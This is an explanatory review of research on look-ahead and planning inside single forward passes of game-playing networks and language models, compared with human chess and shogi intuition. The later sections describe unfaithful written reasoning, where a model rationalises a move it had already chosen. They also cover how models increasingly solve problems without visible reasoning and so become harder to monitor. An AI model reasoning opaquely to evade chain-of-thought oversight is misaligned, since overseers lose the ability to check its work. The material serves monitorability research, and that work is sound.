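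These results rule out the narrowest version of the pattern hypothesis, in which each pattern covers almost the whole board. They are compatible with the critic's version, because a stored pattern for a tactic that depends on a knight, a rook and the squares around the king would still work with a third queen elsewhere on the board. A direct test would need tactics that fail because of a *defence* that was missing from training. The network tested was much weaker than T82, so T82 may generalise better.

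### Ladders in Go

Research on Go provides an example of a network judging a long sequence without playing it out. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a chain of stones, and the defender's forced replies extend the chain diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured. If another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes.

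Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied ladders in Leela Zero, a Go program that copies AlphaGo Zero and has a 40-layer convolutional network. Du built 50 pairs of positions, each pair having one position with a ladder breaker and one without. The network assigned the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one.

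Each layer stores 256 numbers, called channels, for every point on the board. Du found that patching a single channel in the first five layers accounted for 79.9 per cent of the breaker's effect, measured in log probability. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7 per cent. Information can travel only two points in each direction per layer, so in one example it takes at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder. The network had essentially evaluated the ladder as soon as the information could reach it.

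Some other channels seemed to play out the ladder, but Du found that they had no causal role in the decision. The important channel also barely changed when Du moved a stone to remove the ladder. It seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, and the network has similar detectors for the other three directions in which a ladder can run. Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than internal search.

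Du tested only the simplest ladders, which a single stone can break. For these, checking the diagonal gives the right answer however long the ladder is, as expected of a pattern that spans several moves. A probe might well have read future moves from the channels that had no causal role, which is also a reason for caution about probe results in chess.

### Finding a path through a tree

The opposite result comes from a small transformer that learned a general procedure for a simple task. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the links between nodes, then the goal and the root. The network outputs only the nodes on the path from the root to the goal, one at a time.

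Suppose the path is A, B, C, D, where A is the root and D is the goal. To choose the first step, the network works backward:

1. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it, so that the entry for D also contains C.
2. The network copies the goal, D, to the last position in the input, where it makes its prediction.
3. The second layer looks up D and copies its parent, C. The third layer looks up C and copies B, and the fourth looks up B and copies A.
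4. The network has now reached the root through B, so it names B.

Working backward is easier because each node has only one parent but can have several children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about this task, and describes how a solver finds the forward path by working backward and then reversing the result.

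The network learned from 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of those possible, and solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones. To check the explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of each layer's attention head with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should make no difference, and it made almost none for paths of up to five steps. Patching in chess shows that h4 holds important information, but this test also checks what the information is.

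One layer handles one step, so the basic procedure can climb at most five steps. For longer paths, the network starts from several nodes at once, stores the partial paths in unused positions of the input and joins them. For the remaining cases, it uses a heuristic that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends. A single network can therefore combine guesswork with a general procedure limited by the network's depth. This fits Jenner's view of Leela's network as a mixture. But the tree task repeats one simple operation, while a chess network has to deal with an opponent and about thirty legal moves in each position.

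### Plans in Sokoban

The most complete account of planning inside a game-playing network comes from research on Sokoban, which also includes tests that have not been done on chess networks. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the type of network that later studies examined. The network learns by trial and error, without being given the rules. It runs its three main layers three times before each move and keeps its activations for the next move.

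Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. Their best network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained on levels with four. When they made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels.

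The network's improvement when it is given time to wait is good evidence that it runs a procedure it can continue, because it gets no new information in that time. This test wouldn't work on Leela's network, because a second pass on the same position would give the same answer.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* later showed what changes during the wait. It used a probe trained to read, for each square, the direction in which the network will next push a box off it. Together, these directions form a route for each box, and the routes became more accurate over five waiting steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a similar probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. That network also sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster during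 these circles than at other times, so the circling seems to give it extra time to plan.

Researchers can also edit these plans. In the first of the two probe studies, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vectors to the network's activations to mark the short route as one the network would never use and to direct the network towards the long one. With edits to the last layer, the network walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. In the second study, the network usually returned to a better plan when the researchers stopped editing, which suggests that it keeps revising its plan as it plays.

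Taufeeque and colleagues found the connections that extend a plan from one square to the next. When they made these connections 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 levels. This was a single level, but patterns stored from small levels could hardly explain it. They also found that when two routes are equally good, the one with slightly stronger activation suppresses the other. When they cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

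The Sokoban network's design makes a general procedure easier to learn. It applies the same connections at every square and reuses its layers, so it can learn once how to extend a plan and then repeat that step. Each of T82's 15 layers has its own parameters, so T82 would have to learn a similar step separately in every layer that uses it.

Chess researchers have not yet managed this kind of editing. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's vector from T82's activations often made the network play worse, but that other changes to the activations did similar damage. The group had no experiment where adding a vector made the network switch moves. In Cruz's two-line test, disrupting one line made the first move of the other more likely, but this too worked by damaging a line the network already had. It is still unknown whether T82 would change its first move to suit a different third ply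 written into its activations.

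## Is a single pass through a chess network like human intuition?

A strong chess player often sees a good move at once and can't say how. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s whether such players recognise a familiar situation, calculate very quickly, or do some of both. A searchless network also produces a move without any visible calculation, but this alone doesn't mean it works like human intuition.

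### Intuition as recognition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Simon calls intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

The definition grew out of research on chess. De Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best ones at all. Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces.

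According to Kahneman and Klein, such recognition becomes reliable only if the environment provides valid cues and the person gets enough practice to learn them. Chess meets both conditions. The stock market fails the first, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

These are the main properties to compare:

| Property | A person's quick judgement | One forward pass |
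|---|---|---|
| Speed | An idea comes within seconds | A fixed number of layers |
| Effort | Almost none, but the person can go on thinking | The same computation in every position |
| Practice | About 10,000 hours for a chess master | Millions of games or billions of engine evaluations |
| Reasons | The person often can't name the cues | The output contains no reasons |
| Confidence | A feeling about one answer | A probability for every legal move |

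Chess networks can get far more practice than humans. Someone who studied a new position every ten seconds for 10,000 hours would see 3.6 million positions. Monroe and Chalmers trained their large network on about 100 billion, almost 28,000 times as many.

A single pass is closer to human intuition in that it produces a move without reasons. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. Researchers identified the cues by interviewing the nurses about particular cases, whereas they have to use patching and probes to study Leela's network.

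Even the best chess players' intuition is only moderately accurate. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 players a series of positions for five seconds each. The players rated who was better, and by how much, on a seven-step scale. Candidate masters' ratings differed from a chess engine's by an average of 1.58 steps, and world-class players' ratings by 1.17. Differences in Elo rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in players' errors.

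The players were less accurate when there were more pieces on the board. Chassy and colleagues take this as evidence that even a quick impression builds up from smaller patterns. The players were also less accurate when one side was winning easily, perhaps because experts have little reason to study such positions.

### Choosing a shogi move in a second

Five seconds leaves time for some calculation, so a better test of intuition would allow less. Wan, Nakatani and colleagues published such an experiment in *Science* in 2011. It used shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Wan, Cheng and Tanaka (2016), in *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex*, describe the design. While in a brain scanner, 17 professionals and 17 strong amateurs attempted 180 new checkmate problems. Each trial had four steps:

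1. The problem appeared for one second.
2. The player had up to two seconds to choose the first move from four options.
3. The player reported whether they were confident and whether they had chosen from memory of the same problem.
4. The player watched for a particular piece in a rapid series of pieces, a task meant to stop them thinking about the problem.

The mates took 7 to 15 plies, so players had little chance of working through the whole line. In another 60 trials, the players only had to find the king, which helped the researchers separate the brain activity of choosing a move from that of looking at a board and pressing a button.

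*Researchers uncover neural origins of expert intuition* (2011), a press release from RIKEN, which ran the study, describes two brain regions that stood out in professional shogi players. The precuneus, towards the back of the brain, responded to realistic shogi positions. The caudate nucleus, one of a group of structures beneath the cortex that are involved in habits, became active when the professionals chose a move quickly. Amateurs showed no significant caudate activity.

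In a second experiment, the players had up to eight seconds per problem. RIKEN's *Revealing how experts' minds tick* (2011) reports that activity in the professionals was then confined to the cortex. This suggests that quick and deliberate choices use different brain circuits, but the slower trials used problems that the same player had already got wrong, so they differed from the quick trials in difficulty as well as time. The caudate may have been inactive because the players recognised nothing useful in these problems.

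The researchers later had 19 people who had never played shogi practise a simplified version on a five-by-five board for about 40 minutes a day over 15 weeks. By the end, their faster answers were more likely to be right than their slower ones, which had not clearly been the case at the start. In Scientific American's *Intuition May Reveal Where Expertise Resides in the Brain*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes that caudate activity during quick choices increased as the players improved, while activity in the cortex did not change. He warns that this correlation does not show that the caudate produces the moves.

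Experts can recognise a position in much less than a second. *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding* (Nakatani and Yamaguchi, 2014) found that a frontal area of shogi experts' brains responded to real game positions, but not random ones, after about 200 milliseconds. Other areas began to do so after about 700 milliseconds.

### Confidence and second thoughts

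Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy, because they can't tell whether it comes from skill or from a crude rule of thumb. The shogi players' confidence was a better guide. When Wan and colleagues grouped each player's choices by speed, the groups with more unsure answers also had more wrong ones. Long practice at a game with fixed rules probably helped.

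The evidence on networks is mixed. In most of the puzzle positions BT4 got wrong, the right move was its second choice, so its probabilities contained useful information about the alternatives. But in the composed mates described earlier, Leela's estimates of White's winning chances barely distinguished the problems it solved from those it failed.

People can also act on their doubts. In a third experiment, 17 other amateurs sometimes had four seconds to rethink their choice. They changed it 52 per cent of the time, and the new answers were more accurate than their first ones. Some frontal brain areas became active after a choice even when the players had a different task to do, and more so when the players were unsure. A single forward pass has no equivalent stage, because it ends when the network outputs its answer.

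### Predicting the moves people play

Brain scans don't show how much of ordinary play comes from quick recognition. Networks that predict human moves might help estimate this. If they predict well without search, people may not need much calculation to find those moves.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million Lichess blitz games. It uses the players' ratings and the moves so far to predict the next move, the player's thinking time and the result. Without search, its top choice matched the human move in 55.7 per cent of 884,049 test positions. Adding Monte Carlo tree search, with an average of 50 rounds per move, raised this only to 55.9 per cent.

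Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built with the Chessformer design, matched 57.1 per cent of human moves on the same test without search. It has 79 million parameters, compared with Allie's 355 million. *Otter* (2026) reports state-of-the-art accuracy with 15.3 million parameters, and its network also accounts for the players' clock times.

Searchless networks can therefore predict more than half of people's blitz moves, but this is weak evidence about how people choose them. A player might calculate for 20 seconds and settle on the move that the network predicts in one pass, and the network might be looking ahead internally. The share of moves it fails to predict doesn't measure how much people calculate either, since a person may choose any of several reasonable moves. Most blitz moves also take less than five seconds, so the results may not apply to slow games.

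Some of the predictable moves may come from earlier calculation. Maia-3's predictions improve substantially when its input also includes the previous seven positions. Monroe and colleagues suggest this is because players form plans and reveal them through their moves. A player who worked out a plan three moves ago may be carrying it out with little further thought.

Search did help Allie predict the moves of players rated 2300 or higher, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that search is crucial for modelling experts. But Maia-3 does not search, and its advantage over earlier networks also grows with the players' ratings. A better model may simply predict strong players' moves more accurately, whether the improvement comes from search or the network.

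Zhang and colleagues also had Allie and an older version of Maia play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. These are Allie's results against players rated about 2500 on the site:

| How Allie chose its moves | Performance rating |
|---|---|
| At random from the policy's probabilities | 2136 |
| The policy's top move | 2260 |
| MCTS with 50 rounds per move | 2318 |
| MCTS with 50 rounds on average, and more where people would think longer | 2528 |

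Allie had learned to imitate players of this strength but could not match them without search, perhaps partly because it failed to reproduce their calculation. Its training on human games may also have limited its strength. But search outside the network isn't necessary for this level of play, because DeepMind's network did even better without it against humans on the same site.

### Knowing when to think

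The last two versions of Allie searched the same amount on average, so most or all of the 210-point difference came from searching more where it was most useful. People divide their thinking time in a similar way. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million Lichess games. For each position, they had Stockfish choose one move after a one-ply search and another after a much deeper search. They measured how much the second choice improved the player's chance of winning.

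In games with ten minutes per player, people spent about 6.7 seconds longer thinking when calculation improved their chances by 40 percentage points than when it made no difference. The relationship was slightly stronger among better players. People also spent longer on positions where the best move was uncertain, even if calculation would only have confirmed their first choice.

A forward pass can't adjust its effort in this way, but it can estimate how much thought a position needs. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated at about 0.70 with the actual times. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that predicts a different time for each legal move, such as a short time for a forced recapture and a long one for a dangerous sacrifice. It takes an outside program to use these estimates.

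### Shared concepts

Human intuition and a network's forward pass may rely on some of the same learned patterns. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested this by using probes to predict the values of human chess concepts from the network's activations. Many of the predictions were accurate, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many of the concepts became predictable at around the same stage of training, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

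Like the probes of T82, these results show that the network has the information, but not that it uses that information the way human players do.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and humans lacked. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations, preferring directions that involved few activations. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and helped another AI system choose moves. In one example, most human players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and begins regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

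Four of the world's top grandmasters attempted positions based on these concepts before and after studying examples of AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. The group was small, but the result suggests people can learn at least some of the patterns behind AlphaZero's play. It is weaker evidence about a single forward pass, because the researchers used both the network and its tree search to find the concepts.

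Something similar happens between human players. Kahneman and Klein write that Fischer and Kasparov could recognise patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find alone, although the others could see the ideas were right once someone explained them step by step.

### Intuition as stored planning

Quick judgements may draw on the results of past planning. A player who has worked out the same sacrifice several times might eventually see it without calculating. Koch suggests that the brain moves computations it performs constantly from the cortex to the caudate, much as a computer might move a routine task to special-purpose hardware.

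AlphaZero's policy and DeepMind's network store the results of searches in much the same way. Allie and Maia-3 learn from human moves, so they probably store the results of human planning.

The evidence that people store the results of their own planning is weaker. The training study shows that caudate activity increases with practice, but the novices could have learned which moves tend to win without storing anything they had calculated. In a more direct test, people would calculate the answers to some practice positions and be shown the answers to others. Researchers would then compare how quickly and accurately people respond to later positions similar to each kind.

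If intuition stores past planning, it can include future moves. Chassy and colleagues explain that recognising a pattern can bring to mind likely moves, strategic ideas and tactical motifs. Someone who recognises the knight sacrifice on g6 may immediately think of the rook's checkmate on h4 without calculating it. T82's information about the rook move could come from the same kind of recognition. Its forward pass would then fit Simon's definition of intuition. If T82 instead uses a general procedure to work out unfamiliar lines, its forward pass is closer to fast calculation.

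Chassy and colleagues argue that human players nearly always alternate between recognition and search, rather than starting with intuition and calculating only if it fails. In one study they cite, masters played about as well with 5 seconds per move as with 120. In another, stronger players calculated more than weaker ones even in blitz, and sometimes spent over 90 seconds on a single move.

The complete Leela engine resembles a human player more than its network alone does, because the policy suggests moves and the search checks them. A single pass is most like the first idea that comes to a player's mind. But BT4 probably plays blitz at grandmaster strength without any search, while grandmasters can also calculate.

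## What do the chess results say about language models that answer without written reasoning?

Language models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. A model that answers without this reasoning runs one forward pass for each token of its answer. If the answer is a single token, the model produces it in one pass, much as Leela's network chooses a move. Researchers have studied how good these immediate answers are, and whether language models represent anything that comes later in their text.

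### Language models at the chessboard

In 2023, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct turned out to play respectable chess while outputting only its next move. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) put its rating at around 1700. They call the model an anomaly because language models have generally struggled with chess, and even reasoning models have made illegal moves and simple blunders in public matches.

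A language model that continues a written game record isn't given the board position, so it has to infer where the pieces are from the moves. In 2024, Adam Karvonen trained a small language model to predict the next character in records of real games, without giving it the rules or the positions. Probes could read the position from its activations, and Karvonen could change how the model played by editing this internal board. Unlike Leela's network, a language model given only the moves has to use some of its layers to reconstruct the position, which leaves fewer for looking ahead.

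Search helps language models too. In 2024, John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on board games and compared two ways of adding search. In one, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search using the model's moves and evaluations. In the other, the model wrote out a search tree as text before giving its move. With either method, the model played considerably better than when it answered immediately. Schultz's team calls the second method "internal search", but because the model writes the tree out, it is a chain of thought rather than the kind of internal search that researchers have looked for in the chess network T82.

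A language model's chess rating can also come mostly from another network built into it. Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, chooses a move and explains it in writing. It is rated 2697, but it uses a network taken from Leela to process the board. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), that network is rated 2987, while the language model without it is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. (No finite Elo rating predicts a score of zero, so the 514 rating must depend on an extra assumption.) If the ratings share a scale, Queen should score only about 16 points in 100 games against the network inside it.

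General models have become much better at solving chess puzzles without written reasoning. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 900 puzzles. Astra was instructed to give its answer as the first token, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It solved 78 per cent of the puzzles. This score can't be compared with those of BT4 and DeepMind's networks, because they were tested on different puzzles.

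There is less evidence on how much written reasoning helps a given model. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* tested GPT-5 with minimal and moderate reasoning. The share of syntactically invalid moves fell from 0.67 per cent to 0.07 per cent with the moderate setting, but this measures correct notation rather than playing strength.

### Written reasoning that does not decide the move

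When a language model does write out its reasoning, the text may have little connection to the move it plays. Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied how this depends on training. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on chess examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward based on its answer. Two kinds of example worked best. One gave a position and the engine's best move. The other gave the best line of play for four to six plies, followed by how much the line changed the engine's evaluation.

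Training on single moves and training on lines of play led to similar strength, and the best version, trained on both, beat the much larger gpt-oss-120b on several tests. After training on lines, the model's written reasoning mostly continued to match its moves. But the model trained on single moves often played a sensible move that didn't follow from what it had written. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model had become good at choosing moves internally but remained poor at reasoning in words, so it may have been rationalising a move it had "already decided".

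This fits the results for searchless chess networks. DeepMind's best-move network learned from single best moves, so training a language model the same way would probably give it something like a policy that works in one pass. But the evidence is limited because Dionisopoulos and colleagues used only one base model and had another language model judge whether the reasoning matched the move.

They also tried examples that described an alpha-beta search in sentences, including the lines it abandoned, but these made the model worse. Most of the text consisted of stock phrases, so few of the tokens could teach the model any chess. After brief training, a smaller model could predict 71 per cent of the tokens in these examples with near certainty, compared with 24 per cent in the lines of play.

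Even when a model writes out a search by itself, it may not use the results. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) converted language models' written reasoning about a two-player game into search trees, then tested whether their moves were better explained by passing values from the deepest positions back up the tree, as in minimax, or by counting only the positions one ply ahead. The one-ply explanation predicted the moves better for every language model, and including the deeper values made the predictions worse. The models played better when they considered more candidate moves, but not when they followed each one further.

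T82 seems to do the opposite, since it uses information about the third ply without writing anything down. The comparison of explanations is weaker evidence than patching because it relies on how well each explanation fits the models' choices. Still, a written line of play is no better proof of look-ahead than being able to decode a future move with a probe.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Researchers have mostly used rhyme to look for planning inside language models, because it restricts a word that comes several tokens later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could improvise the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" in advance and write a line that leads to it. The paper counts a model as planning only if a representation of the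 future word is active at an earlier position and influences the words that lead up to it. These two conditions are close to the requirements for look-ahead in chess.

The couplet comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". Chess researchers have not yet managed a comparable edit of T82.

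*What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for the same ability. It distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents the upcoming rhyme at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. It found evidence of implicit planning across this range of sizes by steering the models' activations.

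Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found much less evidence of planning. They used probes and activation patching on three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, more strongly in larger models. But patching the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to depend on the rhyme word in the first line as they wrote the second. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moves from that word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads account for about 90 per cent of the transfer.

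The two studies may disagree because they used different interventions. Steering shows that a model responds to a rhyme that researchers put into its activations, but the model might not normally rely on that information. Patching is a better test of whether it does. In most of Ma and Rui's models, then, information that a probe could easily read had almost no effect on the output. T82 needed causal experiments because the same could have been true of it.

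A model that has chosen its rhyme should also adapt the rest of the line to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by changing the features for the rhyme and measuring how far into the line the first difference appeared. The change altered the line more than ordinary random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

A language model may contain information that helps it predict later tokens without having computed it for that purpose. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine examined this in 2024 by training models in a "myopic" way, so that errors on later tokens could not shape the computation at earlier ones. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that ordinarily trained models do extra computation in advance for later tokens. On normal text, the information that helped with later tokens seemed mostly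 to be information needed to predict the current token anyway, although larger models did more computation in advance.

These experiments show that some language models choose a word in advance and write towards it. This is simpler than what a chess player does, because no opponent interferes and the model only has to reach one suitable word. It resembles working backwards from a desirable checkmate, which Jenner thought T82 might do. The experiments aren't evidence that a language model compares several continuations and picks the best.

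### How hard a problem can a model solve at once?

Researchers often measure a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person to solve. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for problems half of which the model solves.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the institute's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong contest students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

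*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. It ran Astra on 37 tests and fitted a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here p is the share of problems solved, corrected for guessing, and t is the time a person needs per problem. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half, and a controls how quickly p falls as t increases.

Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the tests, and the collection had too few long problems to show where it fails. The fit to the 31 tests with short answers therefore gave an implausible horizon of 2.5 hours. To correct this, the researchers added ten imaginary tests, with problems that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This brought the horizon down to 19 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, which is similar to AISI's result for mathematics, but it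 depends heavily on the imaginary tests.

The results for individual tests need no such assumption, and they vary widely:

| Test | Correct answers | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London (rearranging beads) | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 15% | 15 seconds |

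Across the 16 tests that gave a usable estimate, the median horizon was only two to three minutes. Astra's horizon for chess puzzles is about a twentieth of its horizon for competition mathematics, so a single figure for all tasks leaves out large differences between them.

A time horizon also doesn't measure how much reasoning the model does internally. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may need only a few steps from a model that recognises the right method. The chess results make this plausible, but they don't rule out longer internal calculations.

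*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing tracks pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence for a strong correlation between this ability and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The correlation does not show what changes inside the models. They could predict better because they store more knowledge, use their layers better, or both.

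### Why written tokens allow longer calculations

A single pass through a network can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, however much the network has learned. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit by breaking a network into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and counting the operations on the longest path from input to output.

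Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but only three steps in sequence. The network can add four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of results, then the last two. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. Attention has to add up contributions from every token in the text, so its depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

The opaque serial depth of a language model is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that it is at most

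11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length, log₂ T is 17 and the limit is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Adding layers has a much larger effect, because the total is roughly proportional to the number of layers.

Written tokens raise this limit because they re-enter the network at the first layer. Within a transformer, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so the network can't build on a result it reaches in the last layer. If it writes the result down, the next forward pass can use it from the first layer onward. A hundred written tokens allow up to a hundred passes in sequence, which for Gemma 3 27B raises the limit to over a million steps.

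Brinkmann and colleagues trained a path-finding network whose basic procedure can climb at most five levels of a tree in one forward pass. If the network could write down each node as it climbed, each pass would have to find only one parent, so the same few layers could handle a much longer path.

Language models often struggle well before they reach the theoretical limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested them on a task in which each step requires the model to retrieve a piece of information and combine it with the result so far. When they had to answer directly, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, failed at more than six steps. With a chain of thought, they managed significantly more. These models have dozens of layers, so depth alone probably did not stop them at six. They may not have learned to use their layers efficiently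 for this task. Astra has since answered every question without writing anything in a test that requires up to ten look-ups in a row, though the two tests are not the same.

Astra's results also suggest that the model is short of parallel computation as well as sequential steps. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each mathematics question, Astra's score rose by 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network 500 extra positions at which to compute in parallel. Because they are part of the input, they don't let the model return a result to its first layer. The gain was much smaller in most other tests, and in one test Astra's score fell.

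This limit matters especially for planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a complexity theory result about Markov decision processes, a general class of problems in which each action changes the situation and may earn a reward. If some widely believed conjectures are true, a circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size cannot solve every problem in this class. They take this to suggest that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

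The result concerns what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't determine how many plies a 15-layer network can look ahead on an ordinary chessboard. Cruz's experiments give a rough estimate for T82, where the effects are already weak by the seventh ply.

The theory also allows an exception, because a shallow network can compute any function if it is large enough to store the answer to every possible input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this by limiting the size of the circuit, and no real network could store every chess position. But a chess network can save many steps by storing patterns that each cover many positions.

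*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open models over recent years. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Greater depth alone is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's large improvement.

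How a model uses its depth may matter more. draganover writes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times to produce each token. If so, it could learn one step and repeat it, as the Sokoban networks do. Sheffield and colleagues expect much larger increases in depth from designs that pass internal activations from one token to the next, because such models could continue a calculation through a whole text without putting it into words.

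### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Leela's network has every square in its input from the start, and any square can receive information from any other, so the network has a natural place to store a future move. In a typical language model, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, and a word the model hasn't written yet has no position of its own, so the model has to store any plan somewhere in the existing text. Ma and Rui looked at the line break, which is the natural place to store a planned rhyme, but most tasks have no obvious place to look.

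A language model has one advantage over Leela's network, which has to work out its plan again at every move. When the language model processes a token, it can use activations from earlier tokens, so it could form a plan at one point in a text and use it many words later. This saves the model from repeating steps, but it doesn't increase the number of steps it can carry out in sequence.

Exact rules also make the chess experiments easier to interpret, because an engine can confirm that a puzzle has only one good move, while text rarely has a single correct continuation. Either "rabbit" or "habit" could complete the couplet, so if a probe fails to find one of them, the model may have planned the other or nothing at all. Researchers use rhymes because they narrow the choice, but rhymes are a small and unusual part of what language models write.

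T82 uses all its parameters for chess. Its look-ahead shows that a transformer can learn to use future moves within a single forward pass if training rewards this heavily enough. A general language model must divide its layers and parameters among many tasks, and it may have learned something similar for only a few of them. Astra's uneven results are consistent with this, but it could also just know some kinds of problems better than others.

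The training data differ just as much. The chess networks learn from an engine's ratings of every legal move or from the results of a search. Ordinary text also provides a target for every token, but that target is only the word the writer chose, with no indication of how good the alternatives were. Allie and Maia-3, which learn to predict human moves, are closer to language models in this respect than Leela is.

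Reinforcement learning rewards language models for good answers, but often with a single reward for a long response. It also usually lets the model reason in writing, which reduces the pressure to fit the whole calculation into one pass. The chess model that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained on single best moves is an exception, because its examples left no room for writing before the move. This was the model whose later reasoning often failed to match the move it played.
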